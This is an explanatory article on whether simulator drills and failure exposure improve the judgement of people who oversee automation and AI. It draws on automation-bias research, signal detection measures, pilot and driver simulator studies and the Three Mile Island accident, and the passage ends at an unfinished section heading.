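# Training people to supervise AI through simulated drills: what is known about whether practice improves judgement

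## What does an overseer do, and how would better judgement show?

An overseer is anyone who monitors an automated system or reviews its output and has the power to correct, reject or stop it. Pilots oversee the autopilot while it flies, and operators oversee automated systems in the control rooms of refineries and nuclear plants. A growing number of doctors, programmers and officials also oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems by checking their output.

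A good system fails rarely, so its overseers get little chance to learn from failures on the job. Pilots and nuclear operators therefore rehearse failures in simulators, and there are now proposals for similar exercises for people who oversee AI. It is hard to tell whether this training works because three results can be mistaken for one another: trainees do better in the exercise, they become more suspicious of the system, or they judge it more accurately at work. An employer who pays for the training wants the third result but may well be getting one of the others.

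### Supervising a machine that runs itself

Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. The process runs automatically, and a person checks on it and intervenes when that seems necessary. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter of a US National Research Council report, already found it in computer-aided manufacturing, hospital patient monitoring and law enforcement. In a short essay, *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. A textbook chapter, *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, compares the situation to working through a "talented assistant", in that the operator has to work out the system's state before deciding whether to help.

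An operator on the night shift at a chemical plant may touch nothing for hours, because automatic controllers hold the temperature, pressure and flow in every line at their set values. A decision aid, which is a program that processes the same readings, sounds an alarm when one of them drifts and displays a probable cause and a remedy. For example, it might show low flow in cooling line 2, with a blocked valve as the probable cause and opening the bypass as the remedy. She can accept this with one keystroke, or she can first check two pressure gauges, one on each side of the valve. A blocked valve raises the pressure upstream and lowers it downstream, whereas a leak further up the line lowers both readings. If both are low, the diagnosis is wrong, and opening the bypass will not stop the leak.

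Someone who reviews an AI system's output is in much the same position. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist checks the tool's output against the scan, as the plant operator checks the machine's proposal against the pressure gauges, and overrides the tool if she decides it is wrong.

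Successful monitoring, on the account that Gaube and colleagues give, has three preconditions: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Intervening has preconditions of its own, among them the authority to act and an action that is feasible in the time left. This already marks out what training could and could not do. Practice may help people notice and interpret. It cannot add a gauge that the control room lacks, or give a radiologist permission to override a tool when her hospital withholds it. (The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a legal duty does not create the skill.)

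A plant operator has instruments that work independently of the aid, but a programmer who reviews code written by an AI agent often has to produce her own evidence, for instance by devising a test that would fail if the code were wrong. A plant drill can therefore teach operators to check their instruments, while much AI output has no equivalent instruments to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no visible sign. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran generic checks, some never generated evidence that could have exposed the fault, and some had that evidence in front of them and misread it.

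### The errors overseers make

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a temperature sensor fails, and an operator who is waiting for an alarm misses the rising temperature. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice although it is wrong. For example, an operator opens a bypass on the system's advice even though both gauges read low.

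Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students worked at a simplified flight console, where they tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times. Almost a quarter of them followed it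 all six times.

The participants were students in a laboratory who also had a joystick task to attend to, so the rates should not be applied to professionals. Students with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly than those without it (88.67 against 83.68), so the aid was worth having despite the errors it induced. They also put its reliability in announcing events at about 81 per cent, when the true figure was 94, which shows that people can underrate a machine and still fail to check it.

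Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants, whatever the outcome. An operator who accepts twenty correct diagnoses without looking at the gauges has made no errors, but she may still be complacent. That depends on the aid's reliability, since one that is right 999 times in 1,000 needs less checking than one that is right nine times in ten. Studies that count how many readings people look up therefore measure something different from studies that count wrong decisions. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did check, but their tests could not have revealed the defect.

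Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Parasuraman and Riley, whose terms much of the field adopted, called over-reliance "misuse" of automation. It understandably gets most of the attention. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the computer was wrong. They also discuss the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system as a case in which bias against the automation caused harm. Training that replaces over-reliance with under-reliance may therefore leave an organisation no safer.

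Researchers disagree about how far training can improve any of this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that novices and experts alike become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome this. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. But researchers in process control have tried a more specific form of training, in which trainees experience failures of the aid before relying on it.

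### Simulators, drills and serious games

A simulator is a device or program that imitates a working system closely enough to practise on. It may be a full replica of a control room, or a laptop that shows a reviewer recorded AI outputs one at a time. Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real task, either in appearance or in the thinking required. A simulator can easily match in one way but not the other. Trainees who have to compare two pressure readings on a plain screen must reason as a plant operator would, while trainees in a detailed replica don't have to if the instructor announces the fault beforehand.

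A drill is a planned exercise in which an overseer must respond to a staged event. For the plant operator, an instructor might make the aid display "valve blocked" while both gauges read low, then watch whether she opens the bypass. Drills do not need a simulator. A hospital can place a known error, called a seeded error, among the real cases in a radiologist's ordinary queue and see whether she catches it. Letting trainees experience real or staged failures of the automation is called failure exposure.

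Serious games use entertainment to teach a skill or change a habit. One might let a player follow hints from a computer adviser, deduct points each time she follows a bad one, and then explain what she could have checked. Games appeal largely because they are cheap to give to thousands of people, but they usually resemble the real task less than a simulator does.

### Telling better judgement from suspicion

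Catching more errors does not by itself show better judgement. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch 100 per cent of the errors but be useless, because she would also reject every correct output. Suppose that reviewers at a hospital caught 50 per cent of an AI tool's errors before a drill and 80 per cent after it. They may have become better at telling errors from correct outputs, or they may only be rejecting more outputs.

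Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, deals with this problem. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory clearly, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In this theory, each output gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong, and she rejects the output when that evidence passes a threshold. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. Her results therefore depend on how well the evidence she perceives separates wrong outputs from correct ones, and on where she sets the threshold.

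For an overseer, a hit is a wrong output that she rejects, and a false alarm is a correct output that she rejects. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones. Omission and commission errors both count as misses here, provided that one treats the system's silence as an output too ("nothing wrong"). Two formulas turn the two rates into the two quantities of interest:

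d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The value d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures sensitivity, which is how well the person tells wrong output from correct output, whatever her general suspicion. At 0 she cannot tell them apart, and higher is better. The value c is the response criterion, which is how much evidence of error she needs before she rejects an output. She leans towards accepting if c is positive and towards rejecting if it is negative. Some papers, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), reverse the signs, so that a negative c describes someone who tends to accept what the AI recommends.

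A hypothetical reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Before training, she rejects 50 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Her hit rate is 0.50 and her false-alarm rate is 0.05, so d′ = 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.64. The table shows her results after either of two drills.

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | d′ | c | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
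|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 45 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 905 |
| After drill A | 80 | 180 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 800 |
| After drill B | 80 | 45 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 935 |

Both drills raised the number of errors she catches from 50 to 80. After drill A, however, she also rejects four times as many correct outputs, 180 in all, and her d′ has hardly changed. If she had learnt nothing and only lowered her threshold until she caught 80 errors, she would have rejected about 190 correct outputs, so drill A made her more suspicious without much improving her judgement. Drill B did improve her judgement, because she catches the extra 30 errors without rejecting any more correct outputs.

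The criterion, c, also fell after drill B, from 0.82 to 0.40, even though she was just as likely to reject a correct output as before. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the two groups of outputs, and that midpoint shifts when the groups move apart. A fall in c therefore does not by itself show that training made her more suspicious, and the two numbers have to be read together.

Drill A led reviewers to catch 30 more errors but also to make 135 more false rejections, or 4.5 for each extra error caught. If a missed haemorrhage does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, the hospital should accept that trade. But it could probably have got the same result with a memo telling reviewers to reject when in doubt, because instructions do move thresholds. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed the willingness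 to convict but not the ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. The extra rejections can also make decisions worse overall. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, when the AI is more accurate than the person, leaning towards acceptance raises the accuracy of the final decisions, so a drill that pushed people towards rejection would lower it.

Gains in sensitivity do occur in skilled work. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* compared how novices and medically trained people judged medical images. When the instructions stressed accuracy, sensitivity was 1.45 for novices, 2.22 for medical participants with fewer than four training rotations and 2.73 for those with four or more. The analysis found no change in criterion with experience. These were different people at different stages, so some of the gap may come from who stays in the profession. The task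 was also to judge an image rather than a machine's claim about one, and a radiologist can get better at reading scans yet still accept a tool's output without checking it when busy.

In the same comparison, sensitivity fell in all three groups when participants were told to work fast, dropping from 1.45 to 1.22 among the novices. Measured judgement therefore depends partly on time. A reviewer who is warier after a drill may check each output more thoroughly. Her sensitivity then really does improve, because she decides on better evidence, but if she takes twice as long over each output, her employer may not let her continue. A fair test holds the time per case constant, or at least reports it.

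Several smaller traps lie in the arithmetic:

- Few staged errors give shaky numbers. With 100 wrong outputs, the standard error on the invented reviewer's d′ is about 0.15, so the difference between 1.64 and 1.68 means nothing while the rise to 2.49 is clear. Many drills contain five or six errors.
- A trainee who catches all five has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. One common repair, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts, and one trial to each total.
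- If false alarms are close to zero from the start, a reviewer who grows more lenient looks the same as one who grows less able. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this complaint about decades of research on vigilance, in which people watched for rare signals and experimenters mostly recorded how many they caught.
- The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and for correct outputs. Yes-or-no decisions cannot reveal whether it does. Asking reviewers how sure they are, on a scale, can.

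The simplest and worst fault in a test is to include only wrong outputs. Without correct outputs, nobody can measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often a trainee rejects a correct output, so nobody can tell whether the trainee has learnt to spot errors or just to reject more outputs.

### From a good score to safer work

Evidence that training works comes in grades. The American training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed a four-level version in 1959 (reaction, learning, behaviour, results), and for overseers it helps to split "learning" in two:

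1. Trainees liked the drill, or felt more confident after it.
2. They did better in the exercise itself.
3. They did better on new cases that they had not practised on.
4. They did better at work.
5. Accidents or other harms fell.

Each step up is harder to establish but gives stronger evidence of better judgement. Trainees' satisfaction is easy to measure but almost useless as evidence, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident even as they missed defects. Better scores in the exercise may show only that trainees have learnt the exercise. If the instructor's staged faults always arrive in the tenth minute, or always concern cooling line 2, trainees will quickly notice the pattern.

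Performance at work is difficult to score for a different reason: nobody has a drill instructor's knowledge of which outputs are wrong. An organisation can audit a sample of decisions afterwards or plant errors in live work, but both cost money and reduce goodwill. Accidents are the outcome everyone cares about, but they are mostly too rare to show whether training worked. If a company's serious accidents fell from two a year to one, it would need more than ten years of records both before and after the change to distinguish the fall from chance. By then it would have replaced the system and most of the staff. The lack of accident data therefore doesn't count heavily against a training programme, but it means that the evidence for most programmes has to come from performance on new cases and from observed work.

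Psychologists use the term transfer for the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. They call it near transfer when the settings are similar and far transfer when they differ. If a radiologist has practised on recorded outputs of a haemorrhage tool, checking the same tool's outputs on new scans tests near transfer. Checking discharge letters drafted by a different tool, six months later and with a full waiting room, tests far transfer. Most cases fall in between, and settings can differ in several ways at once: the type of error, the system, the workload, the time since practice and the stakes.

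Drills contain a higher proportion of errors than real work, because nobody wants to pay trainees to review 990 correct outputs for the sake of ten wrong ones. If the reviewer takes her new threshold from drill A to a job where one output in 100 is wrong, then out of 1,000 outputs she will reject eight of the ten wrong ones and 198 of the 990 correct ones. About 96 per cent of her rejections will be mistaken. She and her colleagues will notice, and her threshold will probably change. Her sensitivity is more likely to carry over to the job, provided that errors there resemble those in the drill.

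Comparing scores before and after a drill is not enough to show that the drill improved judgement. People improve at a test by taking it twice. If a manager sends her worst scorers to the drill, they will do better next time on average even if the drill is useless, because some of them were having a bad day. The AI system may also have changed in the meantime, making its errors easier to spot. These effects also apply to a control group of similar people who take the same tests at the same times without the drill, so the difference between the groups can be attributed to the drill. If drilled reviewers rise from 1.64 to 2.49 while the control group rises from 1.64 to 2.20, the drill accounts for 0.29 of the gain, and the rest would have happened without it. Assigning reviewers to groups at random guards against the keener ones ending up in the drilled group.

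People who take a drill about machine errors learn to expect them, and that expectation alone may change how readily they reject an output. A study is therefore more informative if it warns the control group about errors in a sentence or two, without the practice, and then tests both groups on a mix of wrong and correct outputs that neither has seen.

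## Do flight and driving simulators improve performance in the real vehicle?

Students who practise in a flight simulator usually reach the required standard in the aircraft sooner than students who do not. Researchers have tested this for decades, and it is probably the best-supported claim about any kind of drill. However, nearly all the experiments measured how well people handled the controls. Far fewer examined whether pilots work out what has gone wrong and choose the right response, and most of those took place entirely in a simulator.

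### How simulators entered pilot training

The American inventor Edwin Link built an early flight trainer in 1929, a small cockpit on air bellows that tilted as the student moved the controls. After several of its pilots died flying the mail in bad weather, the US Army bought six of the trainers in 1934 to teach pilots to fly on instruments alone. Computers later made much more realistic simulators possible. In 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a plan that let airlines retrain experienced pilots for a different type of aircraft entirely in an approved simulator.

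Accidents have since added to what pilots must practise. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a paper on trainee pilots, describes the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in New York State. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings stopped producing enough lift, and the crew pulled the stick back and overrode the automatic system designed to correct the stall. In 2013 the FAA told airlines to train their pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls.

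The same paper credits training with a significant improvement in safety, and reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years. Engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved greatly over that period, so we can't tell from these figures how much simulators contributed.

### Counting the flight hours saved

The usual measure of a simulator's benefit is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

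(flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

A ratio of 1 means that an hour in the simulator saves an hour in the aircraft. The ratio can be negative if the simulator teaches a habit that students have to unlearn in the air.

Suppose that students at a flying school need 50 hours in the aircraft to pass a test if they never use a simulator. The school gives other groups of students different amounts of simulator time first, with these invented results:

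| Simulator hours | Flight hours then needed | Flight hours saved | Ratio | Saved by each extra simulator hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | – | – |
| 5 | 45 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 42 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 39 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 38 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Each additional simulator hour saves less time in the aircraft because students learn the easy and repetitive parts first, such as where the switches are and what the instruments should read in a turn. After that, they spend more and more of each simulator hour on things they already know. They can also learn some things only in the aircraft, and extra simulator time cannot reduce the hours needed for those.

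If a simulator hour costs a fifth as much as a flight hour, it saves money when it replaces more than 0.2 flight hours. The last 20 of the 40 simulator hours save only one flight hour in total, or 0.05 each, so the school should not give everyone 40. The average over all 40 is still 0.30 flight hours saved per simulator hour, but only because the early hours save much more.

The ratio has a more serious weakness for emergency training, because it measures only the flight time that practice saves. An hour of simulated engine failures at low height may be the most useful hour of the course, yet it may save no flight time, since no sensible instructor would stage such failures in a real airliner. The ratio is also hard to calculate for people who oversee automation. It requires an agreed standard that trainees reach after a countable number of hours on the job, and most such work has none.

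### What the comparisons found

*Effectiveness of PC-Based Flight Simulation* (1994) reports an experiment with 60 college students who had never flown. Half practised a manoeuvre on a personal computer before trying it in an aircraft, and the other half went straight to the aircraft. The students who had practised did significantly better. But they also had more practice in total, so the result shows that computer practice is better than none, not how many flight hours it could replace.

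Some transfer experiments never test people in an aircraft. In *Effectiveness of Computer-Based Flight Simulation*, Lombardo measured the transfer effectiveness ratio of Microsoft Flight Simulator with 71 people who had never flown, but tested them in a ground-based Link trainer. Such designs are cheap and safe, but they don't show whether the skill would transfer to a real aircraft.

The best-known summary of the field is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, by Hays, Jacobs, Prince and Salas (1992) for the US Navy. According to *Simulation-Based Training*, a review in the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer, the researchers went through 247 articles and reports and found only 26 experiments with enough information to analyse, 19 of them on jet pilots. More than 90 per cent of the comparisons in the jet experiments favoured training in a simulator and an aircraft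 over training in an aircraft alone.

That tally is strong evidence about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't measure the size, because it counts a trivial advantage the same as a large one. Nine-tenths of the reports were also left out because they lacked usable data, and the remaining experiments are more than thirty years old.

### Whether the simulator has to move

The evidence that simulators train people better when they move like an aircraft is surprisingly weak. The most expensive simulators stand on hydraulic legs that tilt and shake the cabin, and pilots tend to like this motion.

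AVweb's *Simulator Training*, an aviation magazine article, summarises several reviews. A 1990 study by the Navy's training centre covered five experiments and found no significant difference in transfer between simulators with and without motion. A 2005 meta-analysis of seven studies found a small advantage for motion, 0.16 of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. The meta-analysis has the same title as a master's thesis by Vaden (2002), *The Effect of Simulator Platform Motion on Pilot Training Transfer*.

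The FAA ran a research programme on this question with the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory. One of its papers, *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator*, compared a full moving simulator with a fixed device with only a moving seat, and the programme's studies found that platform motion had no operationally important effect on training. Another, *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, describes a meeting of experts from the FAA, industry and universities. They agreed that motion should give pilots an early warning of a sudden disturbance when there is nothing to see outside, because a visual display may create the illusion of movement too slowly. But they conceded that no scientific evidence showed that motion affects the transfer of flying skills.

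Motion could plausibly help with certain failures, but the results show little sign that it does, perhaps partly because the experiments were small. Burki-Cohen, who reviewed the debate, also writes that engineers lack the flight data they need to simulate the aircraft's behaviour in some scenarios.

Visual quality may matter more than motion in a flight simulator. In *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training*, Walker made 18 comparisons of performance with and without a motion seat. Thirteen showed no significant effect, four showed worse performance with the seat and one showed better. Pilots with high-quality visuals did better in some aspects of every manoeuvre. However, Walker measured performance only in the simulator.

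### Flying skill and judgement about automation

Transfer experiments of this kind mostly score how accurately a person holds a height, follows a path or lands. A pilot can do all of that well and still fail to notice that the autopilot is following the wrong signal, so a good handling score is a poor guide to how well a pilot supervises the automation. The two abilities also seem to last differently. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) found that pilots who used automation kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control skills reasonably well, but how well they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation.

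*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) had already reported a related weakness. In the study, 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies in a simulator that appear regularly in their training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot met these events both as instructors usually present them and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from one pilot to the next.

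These were trained professionals facing events that they had practised repeatedly, so they almost certainly knew the technique. But they had rarely practised recognising the event and deciding which technique it called for, because an instructor had always, in effect, told them. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) examined the same problem by comparing how airline pilots recovered from a stall when it surprised them and when they expected it. Both experiments show a fault in ordinary training, but they don't show that a different kind of training would do better, because neither trained anybody.

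### Practising without knowing what will fail

*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of training. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, which was largely unfamiliar to them. They were split into two groups of ten, and both groups flew 14 practice runs with the same types of failure. The control group knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each failure in a block. The other group knew only that something would fail. For them, the type of failure, its timing, the side of the aircraft it affected and the wind kept changing. They learnt what had happened and how to respond after the first run of each pair.

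The main test took place at a different simulated airport. The right engine slowly lost power during take-off, the left one faltered for a few seconds, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft tends to roll and turn. The pilot can hold it straight with the control surfaces at high speed, but below about 80 knots they no longer produce enough force. Adding power then makes the roll and turn worse, because the good engine pulls harder still. A pilot who understands this lands fast, or comes in steeply with little power, but nobody had practised that landing.

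Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four pilots in the control group lost control in the air, and three reacted to the loss of roll control by adding power. When their speed fell to 80 knots, the control group had the working engine at 56 per cent of full throttle on average, compared with 19 per cent in the other group. With so few pilots, the size of the benefit is uncertain. A standard 95 per cent interval for the difference in successful landings runs from about 27 to 86 percentage points, though even 27 points would be a large improvement from half an hour of practice.

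Unpredictable practice did not make the pilots quicker to name the failure. Among those who correctly called out the engine problem, the unpredictable group took about 22 seconds and the control group 20.5. But the unpredictable group responded to the failure better and found the events easier to understand. Of the steps an overseer has to get right, this practice seems to have improved interpretation and response, with no sign that it improved detection.

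Unpredictable practice also did not help with every fault. Before the main test, both groups met a fault unlike anything in the practice, an airspeed display that gradually read too low. The pilots could have detected it by comparing the display with the aircraft's pitch, rate of climb or speed over the ground. Those with unpredictable practice identified it after 118 seconds on average and the others after 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only ten pilots in a group, a modest benefit could easily go undetected, but the groups had differed far more in their landings. The pilots had apparently learnt how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, which did not help them recognise a false reading.

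The pilots took the test immediately after practising, in the same simulator, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until they needed it. Three pilots in the unpredictable group also lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them a valuable lesson, but the difference in landings remained significant after excluding them.

Airlines cannot train pilots for every possible fault. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, that modern aircraft can get into too many states for each to have its own checklist. They want pilots to learn to solve problems flexibly. The difficult questions are whether such a general skill exists and whether a course can teach it.

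### Training pilots for a failing autopilot

van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried something close to this. Twenty private pilots, all qualified to fly on instruments, spent two hours learning to use an autopilot and met five failures that affected it. Ten of them had to diagnose each failure themselves with the help of a five-step strategy: notice that the autopilot is behaving oddly, find the faulty sensor or system, work out what that means for the autopilot, switch to another source of information if there is one, and otherwise fall back on a simpler mode. The other ten learnt the correct procedure before they met the failure. Everybody then flew six test scenarios, four with new failures and two with failures from the training.

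In one of the new scenarios, the satellite navigation failed without a warning, and the autopilot flew past the point where it should have turned. The pilots needed to navigate by radio beacon instead. Three of the pilots who had practised diagnosis ended up in the wrong place, and so did five of the others.

Most of the averages were in the direction van Leeuwen had predicted, with the diagnosis group slightly better on new failures and the procedure group slightly better on old ones, but none of the differences in the main performance measures was statistically significant. The results also differed between scenarios. When a compass sensor failed, all ten pilots in the diagnosis group could name the fault or its consequences, while three in the procedure group could name neither. When the motor that moves the ailerons jammed, six pilots in the diagnosis group could name neither, compared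 with three in the procedure group.

Unpredictable practice made a much bigger difference in one experiment than in the other, although both used the same simulator and the same number of pilots. The tasks may explain why. Landman's pilots practised variations on one principle, uneven thrust, and then needed that principle in the test. Van Leeuwen's pilots practised five different faults twice each and were then tested on four others. They were also still learning the autopilot. The diagnosis group solved only 42 per cent of its training problems unaided, and several pilots struggled with the autopilot modes in the test before anything had failed. Unpredictable practice is probably of little use to trainees who do not yet know how the system works normally.

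Every surprise scenario in the two experiments contained a failure, so neither could show whether the training also led to more false alarms. One hint comes from the fifth scenario in Van Leeuwen's thesis, where the automation worked properly for about eight minutes before the fault. Seven pilots in the procedure group used the most advanced vertical mode throughout that time, compared with three in the diagnosis group. Van Leeuwen suggests that the pilots were uncomfortable with a complex mode, and the numbers are too small to rule out chance. But training on failures could also have made some of them reluctant to use a working system.

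### Startle, surprise and what pilots report

Some airlines teach pilots a different kind of skill, recovering their composure before they try to diagnose anything. Halldale's *First Look* describes one version, called Reset, in which pilots follow a few steps that include a breathing technique and a check on how their colleague is doing. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed airline pilots about using such a method in operation. Blundell, one of the paper's authors, reports that 239 pilots at one company answered a survey. Of these, 87 per cent felt better prepared and 39 per cent had used the method in a real event. Halldale adds that 98.8 per cent of those who had used it found it useful.

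Pilots remember the method and use it in real flights, which is encouraging and more than most training studies can establish. But the survey cannot show that the method led them to make better decisions. People who dislike a course are less likely to answer questions about it, and a pilot who used the method to calm down and landed safely cannot know what would have happened without it.

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for treating startle as a separate problem from surprise. Startle is the bodily and emotional shock of a sudden threat, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the recognition that something does not match expectations, and it can occur without a sudden threat. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight simulated scenarios while listening to spoken numbers,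 clicking a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly, but surprise was not significantly associated with response speed.

A breathing exercise might therefore help a pilot whose cockpit has just filled with alarms. It seems less relevant when an autopilot has lost its position without any alarm, because nothing startles the pilot. Chen and colleagues did not train their pilots, though, so it is still a guess that calming techniques would restore the lost speed. A person who reviews documents or code written by an AI system usually gets no alarm either, and so has more use for practice in finding faults than in calming down.

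### Drivers who take over from the car

Drivers now share control with automation, as pilots do, but with almost none of the training. Some cars steer and brake by themselves, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In more automated cars, the driver may look away until the car issues a take-over request, a signal to resume control within a few seconds. Most people learn about either kind from a manual or a salesperson.

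Simulator practice can improve ordinary driving on real roads, at least for healthy older drivers (Casutt and colleagues, 2014). Most of the evidence on taking over from automation comes from tests in simulators. *Get Ready for Automated Driving Using Virtual Reality* (Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda, 2018) randomly assigned 60 people to learn from a user manual, a fixed simulator or a virtual-reality headset. All of them then drove in a more advanced simulator, where the type of training affected how well they took over.

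Elaborate practice may also weaken the link between trusting an automated car and being slow to take back control. Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016) gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with an automated car in a simulator. After simple practice, drivers who trusted the car more took longer to recover control in an emergency. After elaborate practice, that relationship disappeared. These correlations within each group don't show that elaborate practice made drivers faster overall.

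Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2019) tested this on public roads in *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training*. Sixteen people who were new to automated driving learnt from a video in the car, an augmented-reality program or a virtual-reality simulator. They then rode in a car that appeared to drive itself but had a hidden human driver, which let the researchers issue take-over requests without depending on a real automated system. The results suggested that the two interactive forms of training improved reaction times. With only about five people in each group, the study is no more than a promising pilot, but it is valuable because it tested people in a real car rather than a simulator.

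All three take-over experiments measured how people respond once they have to resume control. A take-over request is an alarm, and responding to it quickly is closer to handling skill than to oversight. Supervising a car that may drift towards a barrier without warning is harder. The driver has to notice the error herself, and she must also not interfere when the car brakes correctly for a hazard she has not seen. Drivers have made that second mistake with much simpler technology. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, describes research on early antilock brakes in which the system's behaviour startled some drivers, who inadvertently defeated it and crashed.

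Miller proposes an experiment that would cover both mistakes. One group of drivers would practise only routine situations in a simulator, and another would also practise extreme ones, including hazards that the car misses, false alarms, and cases in which the car correctly acts before the driver can. About a month later, both groups would face a mixture of familiar and new situations, and the researchers would compare drivers' stated trust in the car with their behaviour. The delay would test whether the lesson lasts, and the mixture would help identify drivers who had merely become suspicious. Miller's paper presents the plan and hypotheses but no results.

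## What has simulator practice done for plant operators?

Simulator practice helps people diagnose the plant faults they have practised, and drilled trainees still show the benefit nine weeks later. It has helped much less with faults that are new to them. Both findings come from experiments with students and apprentices, who used a simulation on an ordinary PC. Working operators often train in full replicas of a control room, but there is little rigorous research on which methods work best there.

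### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system fell, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank that operators watched to judge how full the system was. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow from emergency pumps that had started automatically. Part of the core melted. The automatic system had responded correctly and the operators overruled it, so being more suspicious of it would not have helped them.

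The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later that year, found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared. They had trained partly on a simulator owned by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure dropped, the combination that misled them in the accident. The simulator course also left out accidents with more than one failure.

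The plant's training programme met the federal standard, and its candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still qualify if their overall average was high enough. High marks were evidently a poor guide to how well operators would diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

Training was only part of the problem. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations of the accident, most of which blamed a combination of equipment failures, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. For example, a light in the control room suggested that the relief valve had closed when it had not, a fault that more training would not have corrected.

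### How a control-room drill works

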